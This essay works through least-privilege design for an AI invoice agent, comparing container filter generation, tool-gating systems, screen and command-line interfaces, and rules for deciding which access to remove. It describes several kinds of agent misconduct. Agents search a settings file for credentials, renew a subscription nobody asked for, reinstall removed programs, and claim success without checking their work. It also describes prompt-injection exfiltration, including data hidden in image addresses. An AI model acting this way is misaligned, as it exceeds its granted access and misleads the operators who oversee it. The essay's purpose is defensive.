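BEACON runs each container many times with different launch options and workloads to try to find access that the container needs only under some conditions. For example, the database Redis starts saving data to disk when it receives ordinary reads and writes. A filter based only on recordings of Redis while idle blocks the system calls it needs for saving.

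Kang and colleagues highlight 15 images for which varying the launch options revealed about 11% more system calls, and 15 for which varying the workload revealed 22% more. They selected these from larger sets, so the figures overstate the typical effect. Of the 71 images they tested with varied workloads, only 39% showed at least 5% more calls. But an operator can't know in advance whether their image is one of them.

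BEACON also calculates a functionality score for each policy:

functionality = (tested environments in which the policy allows everything the container used) ÷ (all tested environments)

A score of 1 means the policy covers every tested environment, but it may not cover untested ones. An operator can accept a lower score to get a stricter policy, but a policy that scores 0.25 covers only a quarter of the tested environments and would be of little use for a monthly invoice job.

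In another comparison, BEACON's policies allowed at least 100 fewer system calls than Confine's for about 80% of the 54 containers. Some of the excluded calls may be needed in situations that BEACON didn't create.

Some tools combine the two methods. *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (2020) describes a tool that analyzes the code first and can then use recorded runs to refine the result. A person should probably review any access that appears in the code but not in the recordings, since the task may need it on rare occasions or the operator may be able to remove it.

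Slimming tools use recorded runs to work out which files an image needs. Ghavamnia and colleagues describe DockerSlim, which removes unnecessary files, and Cimplifier, which splits a container with several applications into single-purpose containers. Slimming the invoice image could remove the input-simulation tools, but an agent that can write and run scripts could write a replacement if it still has a connection to the display server. The operator has to remove that connection as well.

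Recording an agent can also allow more access than the task needs. If the model opens the browser for a step that doesn't require it, the browser goes on the list. If an invoice used during recording contains malicious instructions and the agent follows them and contacts the attacker's server, that server goes on the list too. Kang and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the images they record. An agent's operator has to make sure that nobody has compromised its inputs, and should read the list before enforcing it.

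### How many runs to record

Suppose that one invoice in 50 is a scan that needs the text-recognition program. If the operator records the agent processing 50 invoices, it may seem almost certain that at least one will be a scan. But each invoice has a 98% chance of not being one. If the invoices are independent draws, the chance that all 50 are ordinary is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

The operator has a 36% chance of never seeing the text-recognition program run. If they then remove the program, the agent will fail on the first scan it receives.

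In general, if a fraction p of cases needs some extra access, n independent cases miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. To bring that below a chosen limit ε, the operator needs

n > ln ε ÷ ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, this gives 149 invoices. Reducing the risk to 1% takes 228. For a 5% risk, the number needed is about 3/p, so an event that occurs once in 1,000 invoices requires about 3,000 recordings.

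These numbers are optimistic for two reasons. First, there may be several rare cases. If ten kinds of invoice each make up one in 50 and each needs different access, 149 recordings still have about a 40% chance of missing at least one kind. Second, invoices usually aren't independent. The scans may all come from one supplier that bills every quarter, so 149 invoices from a single month could easily contain none. With agents, recordings can also miss needed access because the model may process the same invoice with different tools on different days.

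Looking for rare cases is usually faster than waiting for them. The operator can ask the accounts department for a scan, a password-protected file and an invoice in a foreign currency, and record the agent working on each. They can also switch off the internal service during a test to see what the agent needs when sending fails. Random recordings are still useful because they may include cases nobody thought of.

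### Asking a model for the list

A language model can quickly draft an access list from a description of the task, without any recordings, but the list may include access the task doesn't need or omit access it does need. For the invoice job, a model might add a browser because suppliers often publish invoices on websites. It might also leave out the certificates for checking the service's identity because the task description doesn't mention them.

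A model can also list the tools needed for each request separately. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends a design in which a planning model writes all the steps and names the tool for each before the agent reads any outside material. A second component carries out the steps and receives only the tool for the current one. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the email tool isn't available during the calculation.

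A malicious invoice can't add a step to an existing plan, although it can still corrupt the data passed between steps. The plan can also be wrong. If the planner expected ordinary PDFs and the first invoice is a scan, the agent has to fail or make a new plan. Making a new plan loses the protection if the agent has already read outside text.

Models can be used to limit the data an agent receives, as well as its tools. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, which keeps the user's profile with one long-lived agent and creates a temporary agent for each task. A component between them selects the data the task seems to need and passes on only that. The system adjusts how it selects data based on how tasks turn out. The paper reports that AgentSandbox substantially reduced privacy risks while remaining useful.

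### Two systems that narrow tools at each step

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) reports quantitative results for two systems that choose which tools an agent can see. Both systems use a written description of each tool that lists the facts the tool needs before it can run and the facts it produces. For example, the description of a tool that reads an email might list which email to open as a fact it needs and the email's contents as a fact it produces.

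The older system, Causal Minimal Tool Filtering, searches for the shortest chain of tools that leads to the goal, and shows the agent only what it needs for the next step. Iyer and Babu's own system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), adds a risk level and any required authorizations to each description. The agent can see a tool for sending email only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. RACG also prefers safer chains by choosing the one with the lowest score:

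score = total cost of the tools + λ × total risk of the tools

In the experiments, each tool has a cost of 1 and a risk of 0, 1 or 4. The operator chooses λ, which sets how strongly the system avoids risk.

Iyer and Babu tested the systems on 182 invented tasks with 100 tools for email, calendars and files. They also created 240 attacks by placing malicious instructions in emails and files the agent would read. The agent in the main test was a simple program that obeyed any malicious instruction if it could see the necessary tool.

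| Tools shown to the agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Risky tools visible per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 100% | 26 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 100% | 2.66 |
| Every tool that could run at that point | 100% | 75% | 1.51 |
| Causal Minimal Tool Filtering | 100% | 25% | 0.20 |
| RACG, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0% | 0.15 |
| RACG, λ = 2 | 100% | 0% | 0.18 |

Guessing what access a task needs from its wording can allow too much or too little, as the keyword filter shows. The filter exposed risky tools without authorization, and at 18% of steps it hid the next tool on the expected route. The agent still completed every task, but it also followed the instructions in every attack.

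RACG works well only when λ is set sensibly. At λ = 0.5, it chose short routes through risky tools, then withheld those tools because the authorization was missing, which blocked half of the tasks that required an authorized action. At λ = 2, it took the longer route through the authorization step and blocked none of these tasks.

Iyer and Babu then repeated the comparison between the last two systems with seven commercial and open models. Every model called the attacker's tool in exactly 25% of trials with the older system, and none called it with RACG. The models could complete all the tasks that needed authorization under both systems. The identical rates probably don't reflect how well the models resist attacks, because the test forced models to pick a tool wherever the hosting service allowed it, and the tool lists were very short.

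The zero follows almost directly from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the harness doesn't offer. The task-completion figures are more informative because they show that hiding tools doesn't have to stop the work. But Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks with exact goals and labeled the tools by hand. For real tools, somebody first has to find out what each tool needs, using one of the methods above, and then write an accurate description of it.

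The protection also fails if outside text can supply an authorization. If the invoice agent treated the words "payment details confirmed" in an invoice as confirmation, an attacker could write those words in an invoice. RACG also doesn't stop the agent from using an exposed tool with the wrong amount or recipient.

### Agents without a fixed job

These methods all work best when the task is known. Octopus Deploy distinguishes shared agents, which a company builds for a specific job and often runs as a web service, from local agents, which people set up on their own computers for whatever comes up. The invoice agent is a shared agent, so its operator can derive a list of needed access from the steps, analyze a few tools, record several months of invoices and correct the list when something fails.

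Octopus Deploy argues that "sandbox" means little for shared agents because companies can secure their tools with existing policies. This argument is reasonable for a tool that performs one fixed operation, such as submitting a table, but much less convincing for a tool that runs model-written code, because that tool can attempt anything its environment allows.

A local agent has no fixed workload to analyze or record. Container researchers have the same problem with general-purpose images. Kang and colleagues leave out operating-system and programming-language images, such as Ubuntu and Python, because people build many different applications on them. A recording of a local agent's past work is a poor guide to its next task, and it could include access the agent should never have used. For example, Octopus Deploy describes watching a local agent search a system settings file for credentials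 it could use to upload a file. A recording would simply list the settings file as used.

One alternative is to start with no access and add it on request. *Timeloops* (2022) does this for system calls in containers. When a container makes a call that isn't on its list, Timeloops checks whether the call could trigger a vulnerability before deciding whether to add it. Because this check only assesses risk, it can allow harmless calls that the task doesn't need. For an agent, somebody also has to judge whether the current task justifies the request.

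Operators can reduce the access a general assistant needs by moving recurring jobs to separate agents. If an employee asks the assistant to total the invoices every month, the company can give that job to an agent with its own access list. The assistant then no longer needs the invoice folder or the credential for the internal service, even though nobody can list everything else it will need.

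## When a command line or an API can replace the screen

Some agents use the screen only because a person used to do the job that way. For example, an agent that replaces a clerk may type monthly invoice totals into a form to create a record in another system. The agent may be able to create the same record by running a command or calling an API, which is a set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. If so, the operator can remove the screen, the simulated input and the accessibility interface.

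Whether an agent can work without the screen depends mostly on the workload's success criteria. If they cover only files and records, a command line or an API is probably enough. If they concern appearance, such as whether the labels on a chart overlap, the agent may have to look at the result, but it can often do so without seeing a desktop, for example by opening the chart as an image file.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends using structured calls where their meaning and authorization are adequate, with the screen as a fallback. Unlike a click, a call to submit the March totals means the same thing whatever is on the screen.

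### What the comparisons found

Replacing the screen is only useful if the agent can still do the job, and researchers disagree about how often it can. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared screen agents with command-line agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, including spreadsheets, audio editors and a web browser. For each task, both kinds of agent had the same goal, starting state and automatic check of the final result. Screen agents worked from screenshots and could click, drag and type. Command-line agents used CLI-Anything, a toolkit that packages an application's functions as text commands.

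| Model | Screen | Original commands | Extended commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% | 69.3% |

The best screen agent scored 11 points higher than the best command-line agent using the original commands, even though the command-line agent had a newer model. When both types of agent used the same model, the screen agent scored 24 to 35 points higher. The command-line agent was faster, taking 188 seconds per task, compared with 456 for the best screen agent.

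The last column gives the results after the researchers had a coding agent repair the commands. The coding agent compared each command with the code that checked the tasks, and fixed or added whatever the checks required. Zhou and colleagues treat 69.3% as an upper bound because an agent facing unfamiliar tasks wouldn't have commands built to fit them. But the operator of an invoice agent knows the job's criteria in advance and can legitimately build commands to meet them.

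In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap on 343 tasks in 14 applications, which they had selected as suitable for the command line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% of the tasks through the screen and 67.2% through the command line. It took 622 seconds per task through the screen and 141 through the command line. GPT-5.4, tested only with the screen, completed 75.2% in 288 seconds per task. The two studies share several researchers, and Zhou and colleagues adapted their tasks from OpenComputer, so the results aren't independent.

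On phones, agents did much better with the command line than with the screen. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that used the screen with agents that sent text commands through Android's debugging interface. On 45 types of task, the command-line agents succeeded 60.7% to 68.9% of the time and the screen agents 22.2% to 33.3%. The researchers chose these tasks to represent things that touchscreens do badly, such as deleting every file of one type or finding the three largest categories of spending.

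Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, found almost no difference between giving a model a screen and giving it a text API. They built software for each of four competition tasks, two about navigating to a destination and two about marking objects in 3D scans or videos, and let the same model use the same operations through either interface. With the screen, the model scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher in two competitions and 1.2 and 4.0 points lower in the other two.

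### Why the results disagree

The choice of tasks has a large effect on the results, most clearly in the phone study. Gu and colleagues also ran their agents on AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 succeeded on 71.8% of these, 2.5 points more than the best screen agent they ran themselves (69.3%). On the 45 tasks chosen to favor the command line, its lead over the same screen agent was almost 36 points (68.9% against 33.3%).

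The phone study also ran its command-line agents on large commercial models such as Opus 4.7 and its screen agents on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Its results therefore don't show how much a given model would gain from switching interfaces.

Command-line agents on the desktop struggled mainly because commands were missing. Zhou and colleagues estimated that the original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. They examined 80 failures of the best command-line agent and attributed 94% to commands that were missing or didn't work as documented.

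Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, found the same problem with a different set of 368 tasks in eight applications. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash with several programmatic interfaces to the same software, and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The model solved 17.4% of tasks with CLI-Anything's commands, 68.5% with the application makers' own programming interfaces, and 72.3% with a much larger set of commands that the researchers generated automatically. They attribute 98.7% of CLI-Anything's failures to missing commands.

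Coverage probably also explains why Aggarwal and Welleck found such a small gap. Both of their interfaces offered the same operations, and they had designed the screen controls for the agent, so it didn't have to search through the menus of an unfamiliar program. Of these studies, theirs best isolates the effect of the interface, but its tasks have little in common with office work.

Command coverage doesn't fully explain the gap between screen and command-line agents. Zhou and colleagues' best screen agent passed 61.1% of spreadsheet tasks, while the best command-line agent passed 47.2% with the original commands and 41.7% with the extended ones. The percentages fit a set of 36 tasks, so the drop with the extended commands would be only two tasks, but those commands clearly didn't close the gap with the screen agent.

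Newer models can also change how well either interface works. In Zhou and colleagues' study, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 doubled the success rate with the original commands. Screen control has improved quickly too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* reports that OpenAI's early screen agent scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks. Wei and colleagues list 75.0% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version. An operator who rejected one of the interfaces a year ago should test it again.

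The harness also matters. Gu and colleagues gave some of their command-line agents four extra tools for searching databases and handling files. GPT-5.3 Codex improved by 14 points in one harness and 12 in another, partly because it no longer had to get the punctuation of complicated commands right, but Opus 4.7 didn't improve.

*ASIL* (Xie and Chen, 2026) is an extreme example of how much test conditions matter. Its system, also called ASIL, replaces screenshots with a structured description of an application's state, and clicks with a list of defined actions. On 380 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% with ASIL and 6.6% with the screen, although it had passed 59.1% of Zhou and colleagues' tasks using the screen. Xie and Chen deliberately made their tasks harder than usual. They also gave only the ASIL agents hints about what counted as success, and acknowledge that this comparison doesn't isolate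 the interface. On a sample of 30 tasks, removing the hints reduced GPT-5.4's ASIL successes from 29 to 26, so the hints probably account for only a small part of the difference.

These averages don't predict how well an invoice agent will do, because the benchmarks cover hundreds of different tasks and the agent repeats one that its operator can prepare for. The operator has to run that task with each interface and compare the results.

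### A shell is not a smaller grant than a screen

Success rates don't measure how much access each agent had. Replacing the screen with a command line doesn't necessarily reduce that access. A shell lets the agent run any program and read any file its account has permission to, and connect to any server it can reach. An agent confined to the window of one accounting program can do only what that program allows.

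In the phone study, agents with shell access through the debugging interface could query apps' databases and see information that never appears on the screen, such as notification logs. One task was to find out whether anyone had texted the user during yesterday's meetings, which requires both the messages and the calendar. The best command-line agent succeeded on 48% of the tasks that involved several apps, while no screen agent exceeded 11%. The access that made these tasks easier would also let an agent misled by a malicious calendar invitation copy the user's messages.

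Some of the command line's success may come from broader access. Wei and colleagues let their command-line agent run shell commands and Python scripts as well as the packaged commands, while Zhou and colleagues told theirs to make changes only through the application's commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower with the command line than with the screen in both studies, by 6 points in Wei's and 24 in Zhou's. The studies also used different tasks, so broader access may explain only part of the difference between those gaps.

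Even Zhou and colleagues gave their agents a shell and restricted its use through the prompt. This is reasonable for an experiment, but it gives no protection against an agent that follows a malicious instruction. An operator who copied this setup would grant the agent full shell access.

Adding a shell to a screen agent can also raise its success rate. *CUA-Universe* (2026) added a command line to its own screen agent and tested it on 244 OSWorld tasks. The agent solved a net 41 more tasks, an increase of about 17 percentage points. This is a good reason for a developer trying to build the most capable agent to grant both kinds of access, but an operator with a fixed job has reason to find out which operations made the difference and grant only those.

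A shell can also give an agent little access if its environment is restricted. A shell in a container that holds only the invoice folder and can connect only to the internal service may give the agent less access than an accounting program's window that shows every customer's account. The operator has to compare what the agent can reach through each design, because a text interface is not always safer than a graphical one.

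### Four designs for the invoice agent

Suppose the operator has four ways to let the agent read invoices and report the totals. The shell and the desktop run under an employee's ordinary account, without a container.

| Design | What the agent can reach | What a malicious invoice could cause | What the operator has to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Every file, program and server available to the account | Theft or deletion of the employee's files; programs that run later | Very little |
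| Narrow API | The text of this month's invoices and one operation for submitting totals | False totals | Two small tools that check their inputs |
| Screen of one application | Everything the accounting program shows and allows under its login | False totals; changes to other records | An isolated desktop and a restricted login |
| Whole desktop | Every window, logged-in account and program, usually including a terminal | Roughly everything in the shell row, plus actions in the employee's mail and other accounts | Very little |

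The shell and the whole desktop are the easiest options to set up, but they are the worst for this job. Replacing the desktop with the shell stops the agent from seeing open windows but leaves it with the employee's files and network access, so a malicious invoice could still cause it to send the payroll folder to a stranger.

The narrow API reduces access the most. It could be two tools that the harness runs outside the agent's environment. One takes an invoice number from this month's list and returns the invoice's text. The other takes a table of supplier numbers, invoice numbers and amounts, and sends it to the internal service. The harness holds the service's address and the credential, so the agent can't send the table elsewhere or use the credential for anything else.

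If the second tool also accepted a free-text comment, instructions in a malicious invoice could lead the agent to copy other invoices into the comment. This would expose them to suppliers if the service forwards comments. The tool should accept only numbers in the expected format and reject invoice numbers that aren't in the folder.

A tool with a specific name and well-defined inputs can still give an agent broad access. One of the tools in the phone study ran any database query the agent wrote, and another ran commands on the server behind an app. If the invoice agent could submit its totals only by writing a database query, it might also be able to read or change every other record in the database. The operator has to look at everything a tool's inputs allow to find out how narrow the tool is.

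Removing too much access can cause failures. When Wu and colleagues told an agent not to use commands that read back an application's state, its success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%, even though every editing command was still available. The invoice agent's submission tool should therefore return the totals that the service stored, so the agent can compare them with its own table. This doesn't require permission to read anyone else's totals.

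There is some evidence that an agent can do better with a narrower interface. Xie and Chen compared ASIL with UNO, the full automation interface of the office suite LibreOffice, on 60 tasks, without giving success hints to either side. The agents using ASIL scored 28 to 38 points higher, even though UNO exposes far more of the software. In the diagram editor draw.io, however, ASIL matched an existing agent interface with one model and did worse with another. A short list of well-described actions can be easier to use than a large programming interface, but it has to include the actions the task needs.

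An operator can also combine designs by giving the agent a shell in a container that holds no credentials. The agent could then use ordinary programs to extract text and check its arithmetic, and use the narrow tool to submit the table. This gives the agent more access than two fixed tools would, but it is useful if suppliers keep changing their invoice formats.

### Old accounting software without an API

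The narrow API is easy to recommend when the internal service accepts requests from other programs. Suppose instead that the totals have to go into accounting software from the 1990s. It has no API, the vendor no longer exists and a clerk enters everything through a form.

The operator should first check whether the accounting software can import files. Wu and colleagues point out that most desktop applications have no general command line, and that the ones that exist often cover little more than import and export. This severely limits an agent that must do everything in the software, but the invoice job may only require importing a table. The agent could write the table to a folder, and a clerk or a small fixed program could check and import it. The agent then needs no access to the accounting software.

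If the software has no import function but keeps its records in an ordinary database, the agent could write to that database directly. This would remove the need for the screen, but it's usually a bad idea. The agent could change any record unless the database has its own restrictions, and it would bypass the form's checks, such as refusing to post to a closed month. Xie and Chen look for the "deepest feasible access path" into each application because it tends to make agents more effective. For least privilege, a shallower path such as the form may be better.

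The software might also have a closed file format and no scripting. Xie and Chen say their method can't handle programs that are closed in all these ways. The form then has to be filled in, but because it is the same every month, an ordinary script can type each total into the right field instead of a language model. The agent produces the table, a checker rejects anything except valid supplier numbers, invoice numbers and amounts, and the script enters the result.

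This turns the form into a narrow API. The script has access to the screen, but the agent doesn't, and text in an invoice can't make the script open another window. However, the script can't adapt, so it may type the totals into the wrong place if an unexpected dialog appears. Before each entry, the script should confirm that the right form is open, and stop and call the clerk if it isn't.

A model may still have to operate the screen if the form changes with each entry or the program often shows prompts that need judgment. The operator can then divide the work between two agents. One reads the invoices and produces the table but can't access the accounting software. The other receives only the checked table and enters it into the software, with no access to the invoices. Text in an invoice can't reach the agent that controls the screen, although it can still cause a false total.

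The second agent should work on a separate desktop that contains only the accounting program, under a login that can enter invoices but not pay them or edit suppliers. The operator also has to look for features that let the agent reach outside the program. An "Open file" dialog may show the whole disk, a help link may start a browser, and a macro editor may let the agent run code. The operator has to remove any such features or make sure that the machine contains nothing else worth reaching.

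More detailed instructions alone are unlikely to make the screen agent reliable enough. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote 176 tasks to include menu paths and the order of actions, GPT-5.4's average time fell by a fifth, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. They also found that screen agents sometimes declared success without checking that the program had saved their work. If the accounting program can print a monthly report, a separate program or the clerk should compare it with the agent's table before anyone relies on the totals.

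## Deciding which access to remove

Once an operator has chosen how an agent will work and estimated what it needs, everything else it can reach is a candidate for removal. The argument for removing an item of access has three premises:

1. An agent can't misuse access that it doesn't have.
2. This task doesn't need the access.
3. Removing the access costs less than the harm that removal prevents.

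If all three are true, the operator should remove the access. But each of them can be false.

### How the premises can fail

The first premise can fail in practice because operators often remove a program that the agent may be able to replace. If the operator deletes the browser from the invoice agent's image but leaves a shell, a package installer and an open internet connection, the agent can install another browser. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a shell with unrestricted egress (network traffic that leaves the sandbox) can bypass higher-level controls. Pirch and colleagues add that if a filter covers one channel, such as web browsing, an attacker can use another that is still open, such as email.

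Administrative rights make it especially easy for an agent to regain access that was removed. In *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, b0yan9 advises against ever giving an agent `sudo`, which runs commands as administrator, or membership of privileged groups such as `docker`. On an ordinary Linux machine, a member of the `docker` group can start a container that includes the host's whole disk, so file restrictions on that account offer very little protection.

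These examples show that the operator has to remove whatever makes the program useful, which for a browser is the network connection. If the agent can connect only to the internal service, installing a new browser gives it no further access. Before counting an item as removed, the operator should therefore check whether the agent could use what remains to get it back. Deleting the program as well helps a little, because it prevents accidental use and leaves less software to update.

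The second premise is uncertain because code analysis lists too much access and recordings miss rare cases. Even so, an operator has a reason not to keep all the access the task could conceivably need. As with fail-safe defaults, wrongly removing access is easier to notice than wrongly keeping it, because only a wrong removal stops the job.

This reply holds only if the job fails visibly when the agent lacks access it needs. An agent that can't read a scanned invoice might leave it out and submit a table that looks complete. The operator can prevent this by having the submission tool reject any table with fewer rows than there are invoices. When it's unclear whether the agent needs some access, it also helps to remove it in a way that is easy to reverse. For example, changing a network rule usually takes less time than rebuilding an image.

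The third premise fails when removing access causes too many false denials (refusals of access that the task legitimately needed) or takes too much upkeep. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations of least-privilege mechanisms should measure false denials, delays and the burden on users, as well as the number of attacks stopped. It adds that the field has no agreed criteria for such evaluations.

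OpenAI points out that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push users toward less governed tools. If the invoice agent fails every month because the operator removed access it needed, an employee may start pasting invoices into a personal chatbot account, which is probably worse than leaving that access in place.

The operator can compare the costs and benefits with a simple inequality. Removal is worthwhile if

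qF + U < mH

where q is the probability that the task will need the access within a year, F is the cost of the resulting failure, U is the yearly cost of upkeep, m is the amount by which removal lowers the yearly probability of misuse, and H is the cost of that misuse.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the invoice job will need the browser, a failure would cost $500, and upkeep costs $100 a year. The left side is then $200. If a leak of the invoices would cost $100,000, removal pays if it lowers the probability of a leak by more than 0.2 percentage points a year. Nobody can estimate m that precisely, but the operator only has to judge whether it is above or below that threshold. If the agent can easily reinstall the browser, m is close to zero and removal achieves almost nothing.

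Removing access is usually a small burden for a fixed job because the operator does most of the work once. A general assistant might need almost any kind of access within a year, so removing access completely is often too great a burden. The operator then has to look for a less drastic restriction.

### Five responses

An operator can respond to unneeded or risky access in five ways: leave the component out, block it at the boundary, narrow it, pass it through a checking intermediary or require approval. Choosing between them depends partly on how finely the operator can describe what the task needs. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which access can be narrowed:

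- tool inventory: which tools the agent can see
- invocation: whether the current step requires the chosen tool
- argument: which file, recipient or amount the call may name
- data: how much of the result reaches the model
- delegation: what authority a sub-agent receives

Leaving a component out of the image removes it from the tool inventory. This suits components that no part of the workload uses, such as the invoice agent's desktop. An omitted component needs no access rule, but restoring it may require a new image.

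Blocking access at the boundary is suitable when the agent could recreate a missing component, or when something else needs the component. Python can make network requests in a few lines, so deleting a download tool from an image that includes Python achieves little. A network block also covers programs that the operator didn't think of. However, controls at the boundary usually have no information about the task. Surapani and colleagues note that a sandbox may stop a destructive file command but can't determine whether the user's task authorizes an email.

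Narrowing a grant is appropriate when the task needs only part of the access it allows. At the argument level, the operator can make one folder readable and the rest inaccessible. At the data level, a tool can return an invoice's text without the supplier's bank details. At the delegation level, a sub-agent that checks the arithmetic can receive only the amounts.

A checking intermediary is a program that inspects each request and either carries it out or blocks it. It is useful when the same tool can do both acceptable and unacceptable things. For example, an email intermediary can let the agent write drafts but not send them, or send only to internal recipients. An intermediary can also apply rules at the invocation level, such as blocking a submission until the agent has checked its totals. Surapani and colleagues describe Progent, which checks the tool name and arguments of every call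 against written rules and can deny the call or substitute an alternative.

An intermediary can still approve a well-formed request with the wrong purpose, such as an email to a permitted colleague that contains customer data from another task. Its position also matters. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one at the database or payment service, which may be able to verify only that the request came with a valid credential. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places.

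Human approval suits consequential actions that a fixed rule can't judge. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

Surapani and colleagues would require renewed approval only for high-risk actions such as external messages, payments and deletions. They want the request to show the operation, its destination, its arguments and the sources that influenced it. The person should also be able to narrow or edit the action, not just accept or refuse it. Approval is a poor choice for routine steps because people tire of giving it.

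If a task never requires an action, the operator should remove the agent's access to it instead of requiring approval. For a user who wants an agent to draft emails but never send them, b0yan9 recommends withholding the ability to send instead of trusting the agent not to use it.

### Why combinations matter more than single items

An operator who assesses each item separately can miss the worst outcomes, because two or three harmless-looking permissions may be dangerous together. The best-known example is from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three of the following:

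- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

An attacker puts an instruction in untrusted content, and the agent follows it, collecting private data and sending it out through an external channel. A single email tool can give an assistant access to untrusted content, private data and an external channel. Willison imagines an attacker emailing such an assistant and asking it to forward its user's password-reset messages and then delete them.

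This kind of theft requires all three conditions, so removing any one prevents it. The attacker needs private data to steal and untrusted content to carry the instruction. Willison says vendors have usually fixed these attacks by closing the outbound channel.

Finding every outbound channel can be difficult. An agent can put stolen text in the address of an image it loads or a link it gives the user to click. A tool that fetches web pages can therefore send data, even though it looks read-only.

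The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to agents that change things. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

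If the task needs all three without a new session, the agent shouldn't work autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable form of validation. Meta describes three ways to protect an email assistant. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which Meta treats as removing C.

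An agent's access can also change within a session. The agent could search the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently lose outside communication before gaining access to those systems. The change has to be one-way because instructions from a web page may still be in the agent's context.

Untrusted text can also carry over into a new session. Surapani and colleagues warn that such text, once stored in an agent's memory, can resurface later as if it were trustworthy. If one session reads invoices and saves notes, and a second session with access to payroll and the internet reads those notes, the two sessions together have all three properties.

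Breaking the combination is more reliable than trying to recognize malicious text. *New prompt injection papers* (2025), also by Willison, summarizes an experiment by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues on 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaking. In their original evaluations, most had attack success rates near zero. Attackers who could adapt to the defenses got past most of them more than 90% of the time, and human attackers defeated all 12.

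ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is a commercial example of removing the outbound channel. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing in this mode uses only cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI acknowledges that malicious text in a cached page or an uploaded file can still affect the answer.

Users lose a lot when they turn on ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* lists live browsing, agent mode, deep research and file downloads among the disabled features. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode, which is reasonable if they have little worth stealing and would miss those features every day.

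Following the Rule of Two doesn't make an agent least-privileged. An agent with no outbound channel could satisfy the rule and still have access to payroll files it doesn't need. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't cover mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule is mainly useful for showing the operator which removals matter most.

### Decisions for the invoice agent

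The invoice agent has all three properties. Suppliers write the invoices, so the text is untrusted. The invoices are also private, and the agent has to send its totals somewhere. The agent can't do its job without the invoices, so the operator has to restrict the outbound channel.

Suppose the operator chooses the combined design, with a shell in a container and a submission tool that the harness runs outside it. Starting from the ready-made image, the operator might decide as follows:

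| Access | Worst outcome if it stays as it is | Does the agent need it? | Response | What might break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice folder | The agent changes or deletes invoices | To read, yes; to write, no | Narrow to read-only access to this month's folder | Programs that save temporary files beside the original; late invoices in another folder |
| Output folder | The agent overwrites old tables or leaves a script that somebody later runs | Yes | Narrow to one empty folder per run | Comparisons with last month's table |
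| All other host files | Theft or loss of payroll and other records | No | Block | Programs that expect settings in a home folder |
| Internal service | False totals; changes to other records | Only to submit totals and read them back | Pass through the submission tool, which checks every value | Credit notes, if the tool rejects negative amounts |
| Totals for a new supplier, or far above the usual amount | The company pays a fraudulent invoice | Occasionally | Require approval | Submissions wait while the clerk is away |
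| The rest of the network | Theft of every invoice | No | Block | Programs that download fonts or updates |
| Service credential | An attacker submits totals from another machine | No, the harness uses it | Keep it outside the container | Submissions fail if nobody renews it |
| Package installer | The agent restores programs that the operator removed | No | Leave out | A new invoice format may require a new image |
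| Text-recognition program | A malicious scan exploits a bug in it | Only for scans | Keep, inside the container's limits | Nothing |
| Browser | The agent sends invoice text to a website | No | Leave out | A PDF program that uses the browser to draw pages |
| Desktop and input tools | The agent operates other programs | No | Leave out, and block any connection to a display | Programs that won't start without a display |
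| Accessibility bus | The agent reads and operates other windows | No | Leave out, and block any connection to the host's bus | Programs that wait for the bus when they start |
| Camera and microphone | The agent records the office | No | Block | Nothing expected |

The network block matters most because it closes the direct route for stealing invoices and prevents the agent from downloading replacements for missing programs. Leaving out the accessibility bus adds little protection once the desktop is gone, because there are no windows to read, but it has very little downside.

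The submission tool is still an outbound channel, but its checks leave almost no room for stolen text. Submitting totals also changes the company's records, so the agent arguably still has property C. The automatic checks and the clerk's approval provide the validation that Meta requires in that case.

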